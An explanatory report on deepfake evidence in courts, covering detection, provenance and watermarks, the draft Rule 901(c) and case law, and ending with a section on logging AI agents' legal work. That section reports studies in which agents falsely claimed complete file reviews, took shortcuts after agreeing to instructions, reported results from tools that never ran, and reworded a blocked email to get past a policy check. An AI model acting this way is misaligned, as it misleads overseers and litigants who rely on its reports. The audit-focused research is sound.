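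Some of the high laboratory scores probably overstate how well detectors recognise fakes. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) points out that researchers often make a fake by altering a genuine video and saving it again, which changes the file's compression even if the edit is tiny. A detector can then score well by recognising files saved twice. In court, it might flag a genuine video because a witness had forwarded it. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

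Small edits are especially hard to catch because most of the picture is real. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly, along with 638 genuine photographs. In one case, reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone submitted a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. For 37 per cent of the fakes in the benchmark, at least three-quarters of the detectors tested classified the image as real.

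The best performer was a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1.6 per cent of the genuine photographs. Part of this success may not carry over to court. General-purpose models can draw on public knowledge. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire based on public knowledge that the sign had survived. There is no such knowledge about a crane yard on a particular Thursday. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, with its captions and labels, Gemini's catch rate on those images also fell, from 78 to 60 per cent.

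Neither test included sound, so the figures don't transfer directly to a cloned voice.

### One fake in a hundred

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of genuine items (its specificity). A court system runs it on 10,000 exhibits, of which 1 in 100 is fake:

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
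|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Cleared | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The detector flags about five genuine exhibits for every fake it catches, so a flagged exhibit has only a 16 per cent chance of being fake. As with facial recognition searches, the accuracy figure alone would mislead a jury.

The same detector's alarms would be highly reliable on social media. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If that is right, 95 per cent of the detector's alarms there would be correct. Nobody knows what proportion of recordings in court are fake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges in a 2026 survey had faced a deepfake challenge, but that figure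 doesn't show how many recordings were fake.

Other evidence can change the initial estimate. If the crane recording had arrived anonymously and the manager had been abroad that day, the lawyers might put the chance of a fake at 1 in 4 before running the software. An alarm from the software would then raise that chance to about 86 per cent.

Real detectors may do much worse than this imaginary one. At WaveRep's rates in the compressed video test, a detector would catch 14 of the fakes among the 10,000 exhibits and raise 99 false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance that an exhibit is fake only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

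Lawyers should therefore ask a vendor for both error rates and the mix of items in the test. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors on 79 fakes and 21 genuine images, so a program that called everything fake would have been 79 per cent accurate. Commercial services did best overall, followed by general-purpose AI models and then open-source detectors, although some open-source detectors matched the best general-purpose models.

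### When detectors disagree

Because detectors fail in different ways, combining them seems promising. *LOGER* (2026) describes a system that averages the outputs of five image models, some of which examine the whole picture and others small patches. Maura Grossman co-leads a Canadian team that is building a free tool for courts, in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated.

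The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) reports that Grossman has tried the tool in two real situations, and both times its algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. Two attempts are too few to measure its accuracy, and an inconclusive result is at least better than a confident mistake. The two-year project was nearing its halfway point in October. Grossman said the team had become less confident that one tool would be the answer, and that someone would still have to testify about why they reached their conclusion.

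Checking whether a recording is genuine could be difficult if the software isn't consistent. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that some tools give different results when run several times on the same item. An expert who relies on one should run it repeatedly and disclose every result.

Companies that make generators are more pessimistic. On 15 October 2026, the federal evidence rules committee heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa notes that both have worked on labelling AI content, which gives them expertise but also a professional interest in labelling as an alternative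 to detection. But Anderson also said that each company runs its own watermarking system and that these systems would never be completely reliable.

Independent experts have also been cautious about detection, though they have not necessarily ruled it out. At a 2025 symposium, the forensic investigator Joseph Pochron said the technology was not yet good enough to help trace a deepfake's chain of custody, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). Liu and colleagues think detection from the picture alone may have reached its limits, but they recommend training detectors on compressed video and combining different kinds of detectors, which could recover some accuracy. Anderson's prediction about all future methods goes further than current tests can support. For now, a detector flagging a file is a reason to investigate where the file came from, but it is weak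 proof on its own.

### Content Credentials

One way to record a file's history is to start the record in the camera. Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition's members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*.

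The records rely on digital signatures. A device uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it without being able to forge one. Suppose the injured worker had photographed the crane's brake with a phone that supports the standard:

1. **Capture.** The phone takes the photograph and computes its hash.
2. **Signed manifest.** The phone writes a manifest, a short record that can include the time, the type of device and the hash. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing who vouches for that key.
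3. **Edit history.** If the worker crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. It lists the crop, refers back to the first manifest, includes a hash of the new version and carries the program's own signature.
4. **Verification.** The company's expert opens the file in a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks up whether a trusted body issued the certificates. If anyone has changed the picture or the manifest without signing again, the check fails.

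A valid result shows that someone with access to that key signed this version of the file, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real. The worker could have photographed a screen displaying an AI-generated picture of a worn brake, or swapped in a worn brake pad from another crane, and the phone would have signed either photograph. The recorded time depends on the phone's clock unless an independent service stamped it.

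The signing device can have faults too. In 2025, a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign an image it had not captured. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates. The signatures on such images were mathematically valid, so an expert also needs to check for revoked certificates and known faults.

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's manifest, and many websites discard attached data when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. A fabricator can also remove a manifest in seconds. The standard lets a program store a copy of the manifest online and find it again through a watermark in the picture, but only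 if someone set this up beforehand.

A missing credential proves very little, because adoption is voluntary, as Deshmukh and colleagues stress, and a huge amount of unmarked material is already in circulation. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to the photographs they take, but many other devices don't. If courts treated the absence of credentials as suspicious, they would penalise honest people with older phones and anyone who received a photograph through a messaging app. It would make more sense to ask about a missing credential when the device normally adds one and the party claims to have the original file.

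### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, usually by the program that generated it. Google's SynthID, for example, can make tiny changes to an image as the generator creates it. People can't see the changes, but software given the pattern can test for it. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive some compression and even a screenshot, which would destroy an attached manifest.

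The same idea works for text, where the model slightly favours certain words over equally good alternatives. Techdirt reports that Anthropic adopted such a watermark for Claude in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that Google appears to do something similar with Gemini.

Detecting a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or processed the file, but it may not show how much the system changed. Yu and colleagues collected an image of an arrival at a hospital that had a reported watermark and came from a post that disclosed AI enhancement. A court couldn't tell from the watermark alone whether AI had invented the scene or sharpened a photograph of it. If the worker had used an AI program to brighten a genuine picture of the brake, the result might carry the same mark as a complete fabrication.

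Finding no watermark is weaker evidence than finding one. Each test detects only one company's mark, and someone who runs an open generator on their own computer can usually avoid marking the output. People can also try to remove a mark by adding noise or having another AI model redraw the picture. UnMarker, a tool presented by University of Waterloo researchers in 2025, can remove many kinds of watermark even if the user doesn't know how they work. Liu and colleagues suggest building the signature so deeply into a video generator that removing it would ruin the picture, but developers would still have to choose to include it.

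Companies could also recognise their own output without a visible or hidden mark. In 2024, OpenAI said its detector had identified 98 per cent of images from its DALL-E 3 generator in internal tests, according to TechTarget. GovTech reports that Farid has proposed that companies store a fingerprint of every image they generate, so that a court could ask OpenAI or Midjourney, "Is this one of yours?" An ordinary hash would stop matching as soon as someone re-saved the image, so the companies would need fingerprints that tolerate small changes. A match would be strong evidence that the image came from that company's generator, but an image without a match could still have come from any other generator.

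### Native files, metadata and cloud copies

The interview with the crane manager probably has neither credentials nor a watermark. An examiner would start with the original file on the phone, because a copy sent by email or a messaging app may have lost much of the useful information.

A native file usually contains metadata, such as the time of recording, the device model and the software that saved it. Its internal layout can also help show what produced it, because phones and programs arrange the parts of a file differently. If the metadata names a phone but the layout matches an audio editor, the examiner will want to know why. A recording may also contain a faint hum from the electricity supply. If the hum is clear enough, the examiner can compare its small variations with power grid records, which may confirm the date or reveal a cut.

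Daniel Capra, the federal committee's reporter, has proposed a list of warning signs for judges that includes odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps and a copy offered without its native file. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight items concern anything a person could see or hear in the evidence. Innocent handling can also produce several of the signs, so they need careful reading. Metadata often disappears when someone posts or forwards a file, and The Canadian Press quotes Grossman as saying that the original may well be gone by the time of a lawsuit three years later.

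Consistent metadata doesn't prove much by itself, because free programs can rewrite dates and device names. Records that other people or companies hold are harder to fake. If the phone backed up the recording automatically, the cloud provider may have a copy and its own record of the upload time. The phone may also list the recording in a database between two others from the same afternoon, and a colleague may have received it in a message that evening. Someone faking the recording would have to make all of these agree, including records on computers they don't control.

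The lawyers should therefore preserve the phone and request the cloud records as soon as the case begins, before someone replaces the phone or the provider deletes its logs. If the backup dates from the evening of the interview, nobody could have fabricated the file later in response to the company's defence. The company could still argue that someone played a cloned voice into the phone that afternoon. The native file and cloud copy could not rule this out, because both would be unaltered recordings of the faked conversation, so the worker's lawyers would need evidence about who was in the room.

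## Who must prove what when a party says that evidence is a deepfake?

The judge in the crane case must decide whether the jury hears the interview, even if nobody can show for certain whether it is genuine or cloned. The decision then depends on which side has to prove its claim, and to what standard.

Mitchell notes in a discussion of Rule 901 that a party can present a fake as real, or attack a real recording as fake and make the other side spend money defending it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the second danger the "liar's dividend", because a liar caught on a genuine recording benefits when people know that recordings are easy to fake. A rule that keeps out more fakes will usually keep out more genuine recordings too.

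### Fakes offered as real

In March 2025, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. According to eDiscovery Today, the judge compared them with a third video of Haas that appeared to be real. In the two suspect videos, the speaker's face hardly moved and the lips did not match the words. One exhibit also contained a doorbell-camera picture of a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

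One of the plaintiffs tried to blame Haas for the video. The plaintiffs' account depended on Apple's AI features, but Kolakowski pointed out that these required an iPhone 15 Pro, and the metadata in the plaintiffs' own file listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. She noted that this assumed the metadata was accurate, so it did not prove how anyone made the video.

Judge Kolakowski dismissed the case in September 2025, after the plaintiffs failed to attend a hearing on the exhibits. She decided against referring them for prosecution, calling referral "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". Dismissal stopped them from pursuing the lawsuit, which a fine would not have done. She also wanted to deter other litigants. Dismissal penalized the people responsible, because she found that the plaintiffs themselves had intentionally submitted false evidence.

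Daniel Capra, reporter to the federal advisory committee on evidence rules, calls the *Mendones* video one of the worst deepfakes ever. Judge Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual material, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss that case and gave no reason on the docket. The details came out in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa stresses that nobody has established that AI produced the material. A stricter authentication rule would not have prevented the indictment, because the evidence rules mostly don't apply to grand juries.

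Emergency hearings carry a similar risk. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could use cheap software to fake a threatening message in his voice, play it in any courthouse and get a restraining order. Judges often grant such orders at short notice after hearing only one side, so nobody may be there to dispute the recording.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

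Iowa's *State v. Amyda* began when a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in October 2026. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony gave the jury enough to find the video authentic. The defence had also invoked the best-evidence rule, which in Iowa allows a copy to be admitted unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The court held that speculation about AI did not raise such a question.

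New York's highest court had reached the opposite result in February, by four votes to three, in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case. The videos in that case appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, and the furniture in them matched the real room. The majority held that matching details now prove much less, because people who make fakes often start from real pictures of real places. It noted that one party who had held the videos had technical skills. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* adds that the majority relied on the bizarre way the videos came to light and the long delay before anyone recovered them.

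Judge Singas, dissenting, accused the majority of relying on "sheer surmise". She feared that any litigant could now force the other side to hire a video expert just by claiming that a video is a deepfake.

The majority has a point about matching details, since a fake built from a photograph of a room will contain the right furniture. But how strongly a match supports authenticity depends on who could have made such a fake. Someone faking the Iowa video would have needed pictures of the woman's bedroom, clothing and body, and of the defendant's hand, and the defence did not suggest who had them. The New York clips had a stranger history. The two results may therefore be compatible, but a trial judge who reads *M.S.* broadly could exclude a lot of genuine video.

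Even a weak accusation can take a lot of work to dismiss. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a fight with casino security claimed that someone had altered the footage to add words he never said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police filed a sworn declaration, the casino's owner filed a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

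In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), a man was accused of impersonating a police officer and assaulting an officer during a traffic stop. He questioned whether footage of the encounter from the officer's body camera and car camera was authentic. CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026) reports that Justice Brock Jones discussed at some length how courts should screen electronic evidence for AI fakery. A claim that footage is fake is harder to sustain when there are two cameras, because a forger would have to alter both recordings so that they still agreed with each other and with the officer's memory.

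### What the judges' survey found

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center asked federal trial, magistrate and bankruptcy judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or sound recording as a deepfake. It received 931 responses, a rate of 45 per cent, according to its report to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Only 15 judges had seen such a challenge. Ten had seen one, one had seen two and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges over two years. At least one of these seems to have been about a zoomed-in clip from a video already in evidence, which is not really a deepfake dispute.

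The judges split on whether to change the rules:

| | Amend the authentication rules | Leave them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Had met a deepfake challenge | 5 (33%) | 10 (67%) |
| Had not met one | 487 (55%) | 402 (45%) |

These disputes may look more manageable to judges who have handled one. But 15 judges is a very small group. If they had been drawn at random from a population of judges in which 55% favoured a change, five or fewer would have supported it about 8% of the time.

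The survey can't count fakes that nobody questioned, and its question did not cover forged documents. It also left out state courts, which hear most family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who described those cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. Some disputes do not appear in the court file, and the committee heard about *Hernandez* only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

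Another problem with using the figure of 15 to measure the danger is that the results don't separate honest objections to fakes from dishonest attacks on real recordings. A better count will be hard to get without a central place for courts to report deepfakes, and Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of none.

### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

At present, the low standard for authenticity applies even if the opponent has good evidence that a recording is fake. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) would change that:

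1. A party that calls an item a deepfake must give the judge enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make is not enough.
2. If the opponent manages that, the burden shifts. The proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, or the jury won't see it.
3. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still attack it in front of the jury.

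The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, so that the proponent has time to respond. Capra considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days, but expected exceptions to become the norm because people may discover signs of fakery at any time. The draft lets a judge excuse late notice for the same reason.

Capra's list of warning signs, from a memo of 15 September 2026 that Brinsa describes, is meant to help with the first step. He proposed adding it to the committee's note as eight facts that could support the opponent's initial showing:

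- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a copy offered without the native file
- a gap in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound, or between sound and picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The last fact on the list is probably the most useful, and an alibi is the obvious example. The proponent's use of AI tools is the weakest, because most litigants will soon use them. The list doesn't specify how many of these facts a judge should require. If a missing native file alone were enough, almost anyone could force a hearing over a video that had passed through a messaging app. But if judges required several facts, a party facing a careful fake might have none to offer.

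### The crane recording under the draft

Suppose the worker's lawyers have given the company an emailed copy of the interview, and the company argues only that anyone can clone a voice. Under the draft, that argument is not enough, so the ordinary standard applies. A member of the lawyers' staff testifies that he recorded the interview, and the jury hears the recording.

Now suppose the company gives notice two months before trial and files a sworn statement in which the former manager agrees that he met the lawyers but denies ever mentioning Dana. The company adds that the copy has no phone metadata and that nobody has produced the native file. A jury that believed the manager could find that someone had cloned his voice, so the company has probably done enough to shift the burden.

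The lawyers may then need more than a witness. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge of an item will not ordinarily show that it is more likely than not authentic, because a deepfake can fool the witness too. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia accepted a disputed recording of a phone call because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra thinks that standard is too low when a deepfake is possible.

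His reasoning is convincing for people who only recognise a voice, but less so for the man who held the phone. That man could lie, or fail to notice that someone later changed a sentence, but he is unlikely to mistake a wholly invented interview for one he attended. A sensible judge would give his testimony considerable weight. The lawyers would still do well to bring the phone with its native file and the cloud provider's record of a backup made that evening.

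| What the judge has | Her estimate that the recording is genuine | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the argument that cloning is easy | No particular reason to doubt it | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| The manager's denial, no native file | 40% | Jury hears it | Judge excludes it |
| The denial, the phone and the backup | 80% | Jury hears it | Jury hears it, and the company can still call it fake |

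The middle row shows the drawback of the higher standard. If the judge's estimates are accurate, four in ten of the recordings she excludes at that level are genuine.

Under the draft, the standard also depends on how someone made the fake. If one of the lawyers' staff had used an ordinary audio editor to cut "don't" out of "I don't think I told Dana", the higher standard would not apply, although the damage would be the same. Delfino (2025), a law professor whose proposal influenced the wording, wanted to limit the rule to generative AI. She argued that a wider term could cover harmless tools such as sharpening filters and transcription software. Capra adds that standard tools will detect other kinds of fake more easily, which may be true in general. But an opponent who hears a suspicious sentence often can't tell which kind of software produced it, and she would have an incentive to blame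 generative AI either way.

The draft does less about the liar's dividend, because it covers specific items and not a lawyer's general suggestion that jurors can't trust any recording. For such suggestions, the note points to powers judges already have. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal judge threw out a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had claimed without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

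Judges don't always use these powers. The defendant in *Amyda* told the jury that the video was fake but offered no evidence of it. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal judge in California left a defendant free to tell the jury that wiretap recordings were fabricated.

### Objections to the draft

A very good fake may leave its victim with nothing to show the judge. Someone who appears in a flawless video can't point to a glitch and may not have access to the device that supposedly recorded it. The defendant in *Martinez* asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment to prove his claim, and the judge refused. Under the draft, a person in that position could need the equipment to make the initial showing required to get it.

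The judges' survey suggests that the first step would often be easier than it sounds. Of the 679 judges who had no experience of a deepfake challenge and described what they would require, 42 per cent wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 per cent would accept a reasoned argument. Only 3 per cent wanted an expert. A person who can swear that an event never happened would therefore satisfy many judges. The first step is harder for a criminal defendant who doesn't want to give sworn evidence before trial, or for a company facing a recording of an employee who has died. Judges could help both by ordering the proponent to hand over the native file, if there is one, before deciding whether the opponent has shown enough.

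But if a sworn denial is enough, the liar's dividend comes back. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer has a voicemail in which her landlord threatens to change the locks. He swears that she cloned his voice, so she has to persuade the judge that the message is more likely than not real. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), from an association of court leaders, warns that a need for experts raises costs and causes delay. The tenant may be unable to afford an expert. She might be able to prove that the message is real with the phone itself and the phone company's record of the call, but she has to know that she needs them.

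The draft protects poorer litigants from bare accusations but not from false ones made under oath. The landlord would risk a perjury charge, which should discourage some people. The tenant's case would probably be in state court, where the federal rule would apply only if the state adopted it.

The other main objection is that courts don't need a new rule. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, argues that judges who understand the technology can manage these disputes under the existing rules. It weakens its case by describing the current standard for authenticity as "more likely than not". Judges can't apply that higher standard to authenticity now, but the draft would introduce it.

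The law professor Ed Cheng expects jurors to adjust as fakes become common, until they trust a recording only as far as they trust the person who presents it. He points out that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and the evidence rules generally make no special provision for that. Capra answers that fakes would fool jurors for a long time before they adjusted, and that jurors who distrusted all video would treat genuine recordings and fakes alike. The second reply seems right, because such distrust would make the liar's dividend permanent, letting liars benefit from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Cheng's comparison with eyewitnesses is not very reassuring either, because mistaken identifications have sent innocent people to prison.

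Existing practice is also inconsistent. Of the judges who answered the survey questions meant for those with experience of deepfake challenges, eight had required the challenger to make an initial showing and nine had not. The first half of the draft would settle that point with little downside, and most judges already seem to want something like it. The second half is currently harder to justify because few convincing fakes are known to have passed the lower standard, although few good fakes would be detected.

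The committee has kept the draft in reserve. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, members wanted a provision ready for rapid use if problems arose. But Capra calculated that even if the committee had approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. When the committee chose to wait, Judge Furman said a year's delay was reasonable to get the rule right, according to Brinsa. If convincing fakes became common next year, courts would have to deal with them under the present standard for at least two more years.

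### Louisiana, California and Canada

Since August 2025, Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who offers evidence that they should have known was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing this, can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline.

Louisiana's duty of diligence makes the lawyer offering the evidence check it first. That lawyer can ask the client for the phone, and the opponent doesn't have to do anything. A Louisiana lawyer with the crane recording would be foolish to rely on an emailed copy without asking who made it. But the duty doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, and a diligent lawyer may not uncover a client's careful fake. The duty also doesn't settle what a judge should do when both lawyers have been diligent and still disagree.

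California, New York and Texas are also working on policies for deepfake evidence, according to commentary that Capra's April memo reproduces. In the meantime, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have given judges a short list of questions about where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. These questions suit the tenant's hearing because she can answer most of them without an expert.

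Canadian law sets a low threshold for admission, much like American law. The Canada Evidence Act requires evidence that could support a finding that an electronic document is what it purports to be. In an Ontario family case that CANTECH Law describes, a mother argued that the father's emails and texts were fake and that her own were genuine. Justice McGee said that each side needed only "some evidence" of authenticity for admission, and that the final decision came later.

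The Canadian Judicial Council's October 2026 guidance does not change that threshold. Ontario's draft civil rules don't solve the problem either, because they deal with acknowledged AI evidence and a forger would not acknowledge using AI.

The low threshold does less harm when there is no jury, as in the Ontario court that tried *Medow*. The American draft is meant to keep a doubtful recording away from jurors. Without a jury, the judge who decides whether to admit the recording has usually already watched it and will also decide how much to believe it. A higher standard for admission would make less difference there than careful reasons for trusting or rejecting the recording, which an appeal court can review.

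## What would a log have to record for an opponent to audit an AI agent's work?

An AI agent may misreport a recording that everyone accepts is genuine. The crane company's lawyers can play minute 31 of the recording and show that the chronology entry "Wednesday: site manager informs director of brake fault" is false, but they can't tell which step in the agent's work caused the error.

To audit an AI agent's work, an opponent needs a log, which is a record, made as the agent worked, of what it received, did and produced. Most agent programs keep one, mainly so that developers can fix bugs. The log will help an opponent only if it contains the right details and the agent could not write or change it.

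### From questions to fields

The company's lawyers would ask much the same questions about any agent's work, and each question calls for particular entries in the log:

| Question | What the log must record |
|---|---|
| Which files did the agent open, and which did it skip? | Every file available to it, with a hash of each, and the pages or minutes that it actually read |
| What was it told? | The full instructions, the model and its version, and the settings |
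| What did it do? | Each search and the passages it retrieved, each use of a tool with the exact request and the raw result, and all errors and retries |
| What did it produce? | Every intermediate text as well as the final one, with hashes |
| Who changed the result? | Each human edit, with the wording before and after, the person's name and the time |
| Can someone check it? | For each statement, the place in the original evidence that supports it |

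*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can make a question unanswerable, however much else the log contains. If the log shows that the agent searched the company's emails but omits the search terms, nobody can tell whether it looked for Dana. The judge in *Weber* faced the same kind of gap when an expert couldn't recall what he had typed into Copilot.

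The log should list skipped files because the agent's own report may not disclose them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although all the files would have fitted in its working memory. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

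Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates could be lower on a small case folder. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line, and about 18 per cent of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the text. A log should therefore record which parts of each file reached the model.

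An opponent needs this record even if the agent was instructed to be thorough. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open each file individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut in all ten sessions. Nine people who read only the models' written output failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Only the record of tool use distinguished those sessions from the others. The models are now old, and compliance rose from zero to about 75 per cent once Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible.

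The log also has to keep a tool's raw result separate from what the model wrote about it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave when no tool had run. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The surrounding program stopped when it reached the final answer, without running the tool, so the answer stated a result the model had only predicted. That program was partly at fault, and most of the models were older. In a legal case, such an answer might describe the contents of an email that the agent never opened.

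### A log for the crane chronology

Suppose the worker's lawyers had kept a proper log. This is a shortened version, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Time | Event | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | A paralegal gives the instructions | "Write a chronology of the accident and cite a source for each entry." Model, version and settings |
| 2 | 09:02:14 | The agent lists the folder | Nine files, with the hash of each |
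| 3 | 09:02:31 | It sends the interview to the transcription tool | Whole recording, 40 minutes, hash 7c1e |
| 4 | 09:03:31 | The tool times out and the agent retries | Error message, same file, same settings |
| 5 | 09:05:02 | The tool returns a transcript | Hash b40a. Minute 31: "I think I told Dana before Thursday." |
| 6 | 09:06:15 | The agent summarises transcript b40a | Hash d92f. "He told Dana before Thursday." |
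| 7 | 09:08:40 | It writes the chronology, using summary d92f | Hash e573. "Wednesday: site manager tells Dana about brake fault. Source: summary, page 2." |
| 8 | 09:08:41 | The run ends | Seven files opened. Not opened: draft notes, inspection photographs |
| 9 | 10:40:12 | A lawyer edits the line | "tells Dana about" becomes "informs director of" |
| 10 | 10:52:30 | The lawyer approves the chronology | Hash f118. Opened summary, page 2. Did not open the recording |

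The company's lawyers can work backwards from the false sentence. The lawyer's edit changed its style but not its meaning. The agent added "Wednesday" when it wrote the chronology; the summary has only "before Thursday". The summary had already dropped "I think", which made the statement look more certain. The word "don't" is audible in the recording but missing from the transcript, so the transcription tool turned a denial into an admission.

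They can then work forwards from the faulty transcript to find every chronology entry that depends on it, and check those entries first. The invented date is a separate fault, so they should also look for other dates that appear in the chronology but not in its sources. The log also shows that the agent never looked at the inspection photographs, which nobody would learn from the finished document.

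The last entry is useful because it is narrow. "Sources verified" would have been misleading, since the lawyer checked the line only against the summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found this pattern in software work, where an agent performs a real action and then reports more than the action established. It recommends that reports state what the actions established and include the evidence for it.

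The log should also include retries and rejected attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewords the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the successful email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

### Making later changes visible

The worker's lawyers hold this log, and they have a reason to improve it. Someone could change entry 10 to show that the lawyer had played the recording. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. As the program writes each entry, it computes a hash from the new entry and the hash of the entry before:

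hash of entry 6 = SHA-256(hash of entry 5 + contents of entry 6)

If someone later adds the missing "don't" to entry 5, its hash changes. The hash of entry 6 was computed from the old hash, so it no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of all later entries.

This protection is incomplete because whoever holds the log can recompute every later hash in a fraction of a second and produce a new, unbroken chain. The program therefore needs to give an outsider the latest hash, though not the log's contents. An auditor can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the outsider's copy.

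In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Sealing the entries in batches caught those changes too. Only the external copy exposed a complete rival version of the log, because each version was internally consistent.

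Their system records its hashes on a public blockchain, which makes sense when the parties can't agree on anyone to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log could do a similar job. In a lawsuit, the worker's lawyers could email the hash to the company's lawyers, who would certainly keep it, but this would reveal that an agent was at work.

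When the hash is lodged matters more than how. A hash lodged at 09:10, just after the agent finished, would protect everything up to entry 8. A hash lodged in the week before trial would prove only that nobody had changed the log since then, and the lawyers would have had months to edit it beforehand.

### Events that were never recorded

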